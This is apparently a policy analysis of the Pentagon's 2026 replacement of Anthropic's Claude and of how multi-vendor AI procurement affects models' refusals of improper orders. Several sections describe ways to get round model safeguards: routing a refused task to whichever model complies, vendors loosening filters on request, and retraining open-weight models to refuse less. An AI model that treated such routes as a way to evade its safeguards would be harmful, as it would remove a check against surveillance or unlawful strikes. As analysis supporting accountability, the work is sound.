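Hegseth's own words support the view that having other vendors made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Before setting the deadline, he told Amodei that other vendors were available, and he had one of them under contract by the end of the day it passed. Within months, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. It no longer had the only vendor known to have insisted on those two limits even if it meant losing the contract. Anthropic's departure also ended any chance, at least on the Pentagon's own networks, that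 its models would refuse something the others accepted.

The cost to Anthropic could also discourage the next vendor from refusing. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so refusing could have cost it at least ten times that amount.

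More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. She also wrote that the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic, and other AI companies were the likely audience.

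However, the refusal had effects that quiet acceptance would not have had. OpenAI now says its Pentagon contracts contain exclusions, and two of them resemble the limits over which Anthropic lost business.

OpenAI might have asked for the exclusions anyway, and how firmly they bind the Pentagon depends on the wording of OpenAI's contract. But OpenAI announced its deal while the whole industry was arguing about those two uses, and saying nothing about them would have been awkward. If the exclusions do bind, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. It would then have objected less to limits in general than to Anthropic's version of them or to Anthropic itself.

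The refusal also led to an unusually public argument about military AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for Anthropic's work. Former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The lawsuits made public the ultimatum, the private emails and the government's changing explanations. Citizens and members of Congress could therefore learn what the Pentagon had demanded, which would probably have stayed secret if a model had refused an order on a classified network.

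So far this publicity has not produced a rule that restrains the Pentagon. Lin's ruling makes it harder to punish a company for criticising the government, while the D.C. Circuit's makes it easier to exclude one for restricting its model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for a check on improper orders, because a vendor excluded for building in refusals can still warn the public about an abuse, but its model can't refuse an order if the Pentagon isn't using it.

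On balance, the first reading fits the evidence better on the Pentagon's power to act. The Pentagon got its terms from other companies, and no known operation stopped. The second reading is about accountability, and the refusal did produce some, though this required a company willing to risk several billion dollars and a court willing to open the files.

### Mythos and the value of a better model

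The government remained interested in Anthropic after the designation. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports in the California court's file, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules so that other agencies could use it.

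If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting a new Anthropic model in the same month that the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's designation of the company in force. Lin thought this contradicted any real fear of sabotage, and the government gave her no evidence to explain it. The D.C. Circuit's majority was less troubled because it considered the government's continuing work with Anthropic limited, a description that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls "seemingly counterfactual".

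A vendor with a model that the government badly wants is harder to shut out, even after it has refused the government's terms. This gives the vendor leverage and weakens the idea that vendors are interchangeable. But there is no sign that Anthropic used Mythos to win back its two limits. Defensive cybersecurity has little to do with surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so both sides could cooperate on it without settling their disagreement.

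The vendor's leverage also weakens once a rival offers something comparable, which can happen within months. And a government that finds a model indispensable can try to compel the vendor to provide it instead of accepting the vendor's terms. In February, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take it without the limits.

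## How can a buyer replace a model or change what it refuses?

If a model refuses a task, the Pentagon can move the work to another vendor's model, negotiate a version that refuses less, or run an open-weight model and alter it without asking anyone. A refusal restrains the Pentagon more when these options are slow or need many people's consent.

### Platforms between the user and the model

Military users often reach a vendor's model through a platform that holds the data, passes requests to the model and displays the answers. Palantir's Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, works this way. Analysts use it to gather satellite images and drone footage, which it feeds to Claude or other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report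 from October 2026. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets during the war with Iran and gave their precise locations.

Claude was one replaceable part of this system. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Georgetown analyst Lauren Kahn describes it as sitting "on top" of existing software. It worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". An officer can keep the same screen and data when switching to a different company's model.

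The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian office that audits and investigates the department, plans a platform that would automatically send each task to a model according to cost, complexity and the office's own rules. Cheap open-weight models might transcribe interviews, and more expensive ones would do specialised analysis. MeriTalk reports that Lance Jenkinson, the office's chief information officer, told a conference in October that he wants the platform "to auto-select", but that it isn't running yet.

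Jenkinson was mainly worried about the bill, and he did not explain what the platform would do when a model declines a task, which would matter a great deal in a military system. If the platform assigns each task to one model and stops when it refuses, the user cannot try another. If the platform treats a refusal as a technical failure and automatically tries the next model, the operator can use whichever model complies, and the user may never learn that another refused. Whoever writes the routing rules therefore has more influence over refusals than the user does.

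Switching models is simpler on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. An official told Vincent in September that other software couldn't call the portal's models and that users couldn't build agents on it. Users therefore have nothing to rebuild when they switch, and can put the same request to another chatbot.

### How long leaving Claude took

By its own account, the Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude. Hegseth announced the phase-out on 27 February, and on 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same confirmation.

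The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that on 2 April she issued a nearly identical memorandum, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new version no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A California judge had suspended one of the two designations a week before, which may explain the change.

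Davies's March order covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. She reserved the power to grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she would grant them only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical activities that directly support national security operations.

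Three days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon began asking 25 "power users" which rival models they preferred to replace Anthropic's, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). But in mid-March Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

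Many users were unhappy about the move away from Claude. A Reuters investigation, published in Air Force Times (2026) on 19 March, found staff "slow-rolling" the change while they finished automated workflows built with Claude. People had gone back to doing some work in Microsoft Excel. One contractor said that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Others complied because, one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this".

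On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved, including all of Maven's. However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude at the end of September for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if this work was part of the remaining 10%, but nobody has reconciled them publicly.

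It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon has ended every use of Anthropic's models. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, but he did not rule out other uses. The National Security Agency's reported work with Anthropic's Mythos model might be one of them. The evidence supports the claim that the Pentagon has stopped relying on Claude in its operations, but it may not support the claim that no part of the department uses an Anthropic model.

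### What slows a switch

The model is quick to install. Most of the seven months went to security approval, rebuilding what people had attached to Claude, and getting the order through the hierarchy.

Each model needs authorisation for the kind of network it runs on. DefenseScoop reports that ChatGPT and Grok had to clear Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive unclassified data, before they could join Gemini on GenAI.mil. That clearance does not cover classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that replacing an existing system could require 12 to 18 months of certification. The Pentagon moved faster than this estimate, perhaps because it added the new models to platforms it had already approved.

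Integrating a replacement took longer than installing it because users had built so much around Claude. Parts of Maven relied on prompts and workflows written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir had to rebuild some of its software. Developers lost agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. Contractors also may not know which of their applications depend on Claude, because software companies build on one another's products. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August just to find and report every use.

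Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), expected more of it early in the transition. Users who have learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes may keep checking for those while the replacement makes different ones. So even if switching vendors gives an operator an independent judgment, the operator may at first be worse at catching its errors.

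Differences in quality between the models slowed the switch at first and may have helped it later. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no figures and had reason to praise the switch, but a model that lagged in March could well have caught up by September.

Paperwork added more delay. The Air Force did not issue its own order to remove Claude until 21 May, about seven weeks after Davies's second memorandum, though the order was less than a page long.

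Claude kept working while the Pentagon prepared to replace it, so these months of delay did not stop any operation, as far as has been reported. Anthropic had refused a contract term, but the Pentagon was still using its model to help plan strikes. If the model had refused the task itself, the Pentagon would have had to do without it immediately. No other model was known to be running on the classified networks in early 2026, so an operator might have had to wait months for a replacement or give the work back to people.

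That protection is largely gone. The Pentagon has already paid to approve and integrate several of Claude's rivals, so moving a task between them should take far less time than moving away from Claude did. President Donald Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of June 2026 also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they can add models from several vendors quickly, according to MeriTalk.

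### What the classified agreements allow

A buyer can change what a model refuses without changing vendors, if the contract allows it. The public knows most about OpenAI's agreement, because the company published several clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Public details of Google's agreement come mainly from a report by the technology news site The Information, which other outlets have repeated.

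| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | Bars intentional domestic surveillance, including through bought personal data | System "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Bars independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | System "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
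| Control of safeguards | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to stop a use | OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

The largest difference is in the row on safeguards. A model's refusals come partly from its training and partly from filters the vendor runs around the model, and a vendor can loosen a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. If the reports are accurate, the Pentagon can ask Google to loosen its filters, and Google has to help. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly the more permissive of the two.

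Google's limits also use the softer phrase "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that critics consider the limits largely symbolic because Google can't veto lawful decisions. A research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and he called its terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Fortune, 2026).

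A company can decline to build a product even when its contract gives it no say over how the military uses the products it does supply. Google, for example, withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review in February, Tom's Hardware reports.

xAI has accepted the clause on lawful use, but almost nothing else about its terms is public. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes Google's language as similar to that of the OpenAI and xAI deals. But this comparison leaves out the reported difference between Google and OpenAI on safeguards, so it doesn't show whether xAI has agreed to adjust Grok's filters on request.

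### Do OpenAI's safeguards bind the Pentagon?

OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model than on its contract clauses. Under what it calls cloud-only deployment, the model runs on central servers, and the company does not install it on "edge devices", such as drones, where the military could use it out of OpenAI's sight. OpenAI also runs a "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses and that OpenAI can update itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

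If this works as OpenAI describes, the company can detect and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI makes the same comparison, saying that other AI companies reduced their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

Keeping the model in the cloud restricts weapons more than it restricts surveillance. A drone that has to work without a connection can't use a model on a distant server, though a weapon with a reliable link could in principle take instructions from one. Mass surveillance needs no edge device, since it consists largely of combining and searching records in a data centre. Protection against surveillance therefore depends on the classifiers and the contract.

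Critics doubt the contract's limits on surveillance. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI objects to the word "intentionally". US agencies have long collected information about Americans while targeting foreigners, and have called that collection incidental. Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, adds that the Pentagon might not count compiling files on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the agreement's published clauses don't define "surveillance".

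Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, has added to the confusion. When a member of the public asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. But a declassified 2022 intelligence report described agencies, including the Pentagon, collecting this kind of data, and the Pentagon's lawyers had approved buying Americans' location records without a warrant.

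The clause OpenAI added on 2 March applies to that practice because it covers tracking people through commercially acquired information. If the clause is binding, it forbids something the Pentagon believes is legal, so it is stricter than "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also says the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Carson does not believe this exclusion is in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract would clear the matter up.

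OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own policies, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. But the published clause on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. The only dated reference is to the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. NSPM-11 required Hegseth to issue an updated directive within 90 days, so the Pentagon and OpenAI may soon disagree about which version applies.

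OpenAI's control over its safety stack is therefore a stronger check than its contract clauses, if the company is willing to use it against a large customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. His statement doesn't rule out OpenAI blocking a request, but it doesn't suggest that the company is preparing to do so often.

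### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

P00003, a version of OpenAI's agreement, suggests that the Pentagon wanted refusals reduced in the model itself. It lists what the company must deliver and, under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify what the models would work on or which requests they should stop refusing.

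OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the contract, and OpenAI calls the document an early draft. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. The government's lawyer withdrew the initial confirmation that the disputed document was the signed version, and days later said that it was not final and that the right one would follow. A Pentagon official promised The Intercept an explanation of the mix-up and then stopped replying. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

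The next version of the agreement, signed on 27 February, has the same heading, but the government has blacked out all the text under it. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept some duty to test and refine special models for national security. The public can't see what standard those models have to meet, and the denials, even if entirely accurate, don't reveal it.

A low refusal rate is not improper in itself, because ordinary models refuse much legitimate military work. A targeting officer, for example, can't use a chatbot that won't discuss targets. Anthropic also accepted this when it made Claude Gov.

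The phrase is troubling if it means a low refusal rate across all requests. A developer can train a model to help with lawful strikes and still refuse to plan a massacre, but a single overall target rewards the developer for removing refusals of both. A buyer concerned about improper orders would want the refusal rate on unlawful requests measured separately. Nothing public indicates whether the Pentagon has asked any vendor for that.

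### Contract templates on "unbiased AI"

The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" sets common requirements for all vendors. According to MeriTalk, compliance is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon may adapt the model contract clauses to the complexity and risk of what it is buying.

Vendors may have to provide their acceptable-use policies, documentation of the model and a way for users to report outputs that seem to break the principles. For riskier systems, officials can also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The clauses are material terms of the contract, so a vendor is in breach if it receives a complaint and doesn't take the required corrective action. The rules also apply to subcontractors that supply the AI.

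It is unclear whether this guidance applies to national security systems, the legal category that includes the military's classified networks. MeriTalk doesn't report that they are either exempt or covered. NSPM-11 does apply to national security work, and it separately forbids using AI to "embed ideological bias", as NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports. A similar principle therefore applies to classified work, even if the October complaint procedure does not.

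The templates give the Pentagon a legitimate way to find out how vendors filter their models. An official could also use this information to identify safeguards to object to. If a model declined a task for a moral reason, the official might complain that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The principles could be read that way, though no such use has been reported. A refusal that cites a specific law would be easier to defend.

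### When vendors may not switch a model off

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that the military depends on. Council on Foreign Relations analysts describe this as a ban on "kill switches", punishable by loss of the contract.

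The military has a strong case for this rule. A unit in combat should not lose a tool because a company changes its mind, and a secret change would be worse. But the rule also removes a vendor's most forceful response to abuse. OpenAI says it can terminate its agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms, and can update its classifiers at will. If agencies write the memorandum's demand into OpenAI's contract, a stricter classifier could count as degrading the system, and OpenAI would need permission from the customer it was trying to restrain.

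Accounts differ on how strictly the memorandum treats vendors that limit use. Breaking Defense reports that it orders agencies to terminate contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with narrow waivers. MeriTalk says the memorandum allows termination when a company repeatedly acts against the policy. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) says that agencies outside the Pentagon need not adopt its "all lawful uses" standard. On paper, an intelligence agency could therefore still accept terms that the Pentagon would reject.

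### Open-weight models

A buyer with an open-weight model can replace it, or retrain it to refuse fewer or more requests, without the vendor's agreement. Because the buyer holds the parameters, the developer can't withdraw the model, update it or watch how people use it. The developer's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer can't see into a classified network, so it would depend on somebody telling it about a violation.

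The Pentagon has begun moving toward open models through its May 2026 agreements with Nvidia and with Reflection, which plans to release such models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for their missions. Nvidia's models are meant to support agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

In a conversation quoted by TechSpot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open source improves "safety and security". He sells open models, but part of his argument is sound, because an inspector can test the exact copy that the military uses and no vendor can quietly change it afterwards. The buyer can still change it, however, so a test result stays valid only if someone other than the operator controls the approved copy.

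Open weights would also ease one of the fears behind the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, that a vendor could change its model through updates. A developer that has handed over the weights can't force an update on anyone, though its original training still shapes what the model does. The ruling therefore gives the Pentagon another reason to prefer open-weight models, and vendors who fear a designation a reason to offer them.

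No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has altered an open-weight model to remove refusals, or that Nemotron can yet replace the leading closed models in demanding work. If Nemotron is much less capable, an operator who switches to it after a closed model refuses will get worse results, though that may hardly matter for a routine step in a larger operation.

### How far several vendors come to act as one

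A platform such as Maven does not remove the differences between models. It lets the operator or a routing rule send a task to whichever model accepts it, so several vendors function as a single supplier. The differences between models then determine which company does the work.

A buyer needs only one compliant model to get around the others' refusals. Suppose three vendors' models each refuse an improper order 90% of the time, independently. An operator who can try all three will be refused by every one 73% of the time. If he can also try a fourth model that someone has altered to refuse only 1% of the time, all four will refuse less than 1% of the time. The fourth could be an open-weight model or a closed model whose vendor must loosen its filters on request. The Pentagon would not have to persuade OpenAI to give up its safeguards as long as another company's model could do the same task.

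If all four models had to agree before an order went ahead, the altered model would do little harm, because the three strict models would still stop the order 99.9% of the time. Pressure on every vendor at once is more damaging, because requiring agreement protects little when every model seldom refuses. Clauses and refusal targets shared by all vendors could therefore weaken even a future rule that makes the models check one another, while a single lenient vendor matters mainly when the buyer can choose which model to use.

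Vendors' terms still differ. OpenAI says it controls its safeguards, Google has reportedly given up much of its control, and xAI's position is unknown. These differences give an operator a reason to choose one company over another. For example, if OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies holds, the NSA has to use other suppliers unless it signs a separate agreement with OpenAI. Any surveillance task that OpenAI would have blocked would then go to a model without OpenAI's safeguards.

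## Does buying from several vendors mainly serve competition?

Officials have said they buy AI from several vendors mainly to get the best available model and to avoid depending on one company. When CDAO announced the four awards in July 2025, it said they would speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, broaden its experience with frontier models and help the companies understand national security work. The winners would still have to compete for individual pieces of work, called task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

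Emil Michael gave a fuller explanation in September 2026. He said, as Vincent reported, that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. If the Pentagon had picked a model that then fell behind, troops would have been stuck with a worse tool. Michael spoke with hindsight and had reason to present the move away from Claude as good policy, but his argument would have been just as sound in 2025.

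White House officials put more weight on secure supply than on competition. Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that in April 2026 they were drafting a memorandum urging national security agencies to use several AI providers, because depending on one would leave the agencies vulnerable. President Trump signed the final version, NSPM-11, in June.

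Officials do not appear to have named diverse AI judgment, or a check on the government itself, as an aim. The War Department came closest in a release of 1 May 2026, when it promised troops a "diverse suite of AI capabilities", but it presented this variety as a source of flexibility and better tools. It also said that American leadership in AI depends on developers who allow "full and effective use" of their models in military missions, which is hard to reconcile with valuing a developer for what its model refuses.

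The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) relies on people to exercise restraint. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, and the White House summary calls for AI systems that are steerable, controllable and accountable through the chain of command. But commanders and agency heads are often the people whose orders a check would need to stop.

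Buying from several vendors could restrain a government even if that isn't one of the official reasons for doing it. But the official reasons suggest that officials won't make a special effort to preserve differences in what models refuse, and may treat those differences as defects.

### Rules against vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in happens when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays even if a better product is available. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, issued rules against lock-in in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Under the rules, agencies should seek contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere, give them rights to code produced under the contract and make prices clear. Vendors should also pass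 on the knowledge a successor would need.

Vought justified these OMB rules by writing that competition lets the government buy "the best solutions at lower cost to the taxpayer". The memorandum also suggests that agencies should favour vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts, because these push customers to do all their business with one company.

The rules don't cover the intelligence agencies or AI bought as part of a national security system, so they leave out most of the work discussed here. They also apply only to contracts and renewals from about the end of September 2025, after the Pentagon made its four awards. The Pentagon has since voluntarily adopted the same goal for its classified networks.

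Measures against lock-in make it easier to leave a vendor for any reason. An agency that can easily move its data and prompts can switch when a vendor raises its prices, lets quality decline or refuses a request.

### The fighter engine competition

Defence buyers had good reasons to want a second supplier long before AI. In the early 1980s, Pratt & Whitney made all the engines for the F-14, F-15 and F-16 fighters. Critics complained of high costs and said the company was slow to address the government's concerns. Safety problems were especially worrying in the F-16, which has only one engine. The US Air Force therefore paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in 1983 it began an annual competition between the two companies.

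The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the first contracts in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). The Air Force had given General Electric the F-16 engines and Pratt & Whitney the F-15 engines, although giving everything to either company would have been cheaper at first. It expected the split to bring savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors, more factories to call on in a war and protection if one production line stopped.

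The companies then competed for a larger share each year. General Electric won the most orders in each of the first three years, for a total of 517 engines to Pratt & Whitney's 358, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*. Pratt & Whitney took the lead in the fourth year, with 181 of 328 engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*. The second-place company still won about 41% of the orders over the first three years and about 45% in the fourth.

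The competition seems to have benefited the Air Force. Over the first four years, it spent nearly 30% less on buying engines than it had originally estimated, and about 21% less over the engines' whole lives, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). The engines also lasted longer, with the minimum use between overhauls of an engine's hottest section rising from 1,800 cycles to 4,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*. The magazine's later article *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) says reliability had been the main goal from the start, ahead of price.

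A second supplier doesn't always pay for itself. When Congress wanted two engines for the F-35 fighter, GAO estimated that the second would cost $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would have to cut costs by 10% to 12% to recover the money. GAO thought this was likely, given the F-16's history. But according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, the Pentagon's cost analysts put the required saving at 25%, and the Pentagon chose to buy only one engine because nothing guaranteed that the savings would exceed the initial costs.

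A second supplier does not always provide a second design. In the 1980s the Navy hired Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's F404 engine from General Electric's drawings. Officials told GAO that this made the contractors somewhat more responsive but gave no competition in design. A second manufacturer would also have done little to protect the Navy from a flaw in the drawings. Buying one AI model through two cloud companies has the same weakness, because both copies will tend to refuse or accept the same requests.

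None of the benefits of the engine competition involved restraining the Air Force. An engine can't refuse a mission, and the "responsiveness" that buyers valued meant that a company did more of what its customer wanted. For an AI company, that can include training its model to refuse less.

### How AI models differ from engines

Adding an AI vendor costs far less than developing another jet engine. The four AI awards in 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than a quarter of GAO's lower estimate for the second F-35 engine. The vendors had already built their models for commercial customers, so the Pentagon mainly pays for security approval, integration and use. Splitting an engine order also raises the price of each engine, because factories become more efficient as they make more. Copying a model costs almost nothing, though the computing needed to run it is expensive.

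Companies were competing hard on price for government customers even before the awards. Washington Technology reports that in April 2025 Google temporarily cut the price of its Workspace office software by 71% for all federal agencies, and several other companies followed with their own offers. The discount suggests how far these companies will cut prices to win government business, though Workspace is not a military AI model.

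AI also changes faster than jet engines do. Engines stay in service for decades, so each year's choice committed the Air Force for a long time. An AI vendor whose model lags this month may lead after its next release, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep several vendors under contract and move work between them often.

The models are only partial substitutes. The two F-35 engines had to fit the same aircraft, but Michael said that AI models have "different attributes depending on the mission". Users may choose one model for speed and another for careful analysis. An operator who switches because a model refused can therefore look just like one who wanted a faster answer, unless the system records the refusal.

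### Do rivals bid safeguards down?

Vendors compete on their terms of use as well as on price and quality, so they may cut safeguards to win business.

OpenAI and Google have both loosened their policies on military use. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for surveillance and weapons in 2025, according to The Intercept. Competition may have contributed, but so may changing views about war and national security. A company that drops a blanket ban may still refuse some military uses.

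The Pentagon seems to have understood the value of having rival suppliers. Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that a senior official was confident, about a week before the break with Anthropic, that Google and OpenAI would accept "all lawful use", though others familiar with the talks were much less sure. After the Pentagon signed its May agreements, Valinsky noted in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that signing so many competitors could give the government leverage over Anthropic, which was missing out on the revenue.

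The vendors might also have taken the same position. On the morning of the Pentagon's deadline, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that other companies independently agreed with them. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) suggested that this could make Anthropic harder to replace. But by that night, OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

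In its published statement, OpenAI presents that agreement as an attempt to protect the whole industry. It says it was trying to calm the conflict, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* quotes Altman as saying that everyone should be willing to accept the terms.

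Equal terms could stop rivals from undercutting one another, but only if the Pentagon also refused to accept weaker terms. Nothing OpenAI has published commits the Pentagon to that. Equal terms can also keep limits from getting stricter, because once one company has called a set of limits reasonable, a company that asks for more looks difficult to work with.

This mattered because OpenAI's limits were initially close to what the law and Pentagon policy already required. A person familiar with the agreement said the aim was not to invent new legal standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported on 1 March that the first version did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, a prohibition Anthropic considered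 essential to preventing mass surveillance. The next day OpenAI announced the added clause on tracking Americans through commercially acquired data.

The addition is evidence against the simplest version of the bidding-down argument, because OpenAI obtained a stricter clause after public criticism even though it had already won the agreement. AI companies also compete for staff and consumers, some of whom care about military limits. Pressure from these people is probably strongest while the public is paying attention.

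### Why a common line is hard to hold

A critic in The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have joined Anthropic in insisting on its red lines, which would probably have left xAI as the only exception. With only xAI left, the Pentagon would still have had an alternative to accepting the limits, though a much weaker one.

Each additional vendor makes a shared refusal more fragile. Suppose one vendor refuses, and each of its rivals has an 80% chance of refusing too, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 80% with one rival, 51% with three, and 26% with six. In practice, vendors watch one another, so one vendor's firm refusal may encourage the rest, while one defection may lead the others to give up.

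Competitors that agree with each other on the terms they will offer a customer may also break antitrust law. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to treat all vendors alike, which carries less legal risk but leaves the decision to the Pentagon. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also planned a working group that would include OpenAI, other AI developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. Vendors could use the group to defend shared limits, but it could also help the Pentagon press them all for the same concessions.

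Employees can organise across companies more easily than their employers can. Google and OpenAI staff publicly supported Anthropic in 2026, as Fortune reported, but both companies still took on classified work. In 2018, a protest by thousands of Google employees did lead the company to withdraw for a time from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse battlefield intelligence. But the programme continued. Palantir quickly took over the contract, and Microsoft and Amazon later joined the project, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

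### What the later agreements show

Google's classified agreement, signed two months after OpenAI's, is the best available test of whether the Pentagon granted OpenAI's request to offer other AI companies the same terms. Google reportedly gave the Pentagon more control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. Either the Pentagon offered Google the same terms and Google accepted weaker ones, or the Pentagon didn't do what OpenAI had asked. Neither company has said publicly which happened.

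The vendors still state similar limits in public. Google told Axios that it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and OpenAI says much the same. Vendors can therefore compete by weakening enforcement while keeping the same stated limits. Requiring each vendor to state its limits wouldn't reveal this, because the important differences are in who controls the filters and what happens after a violation.

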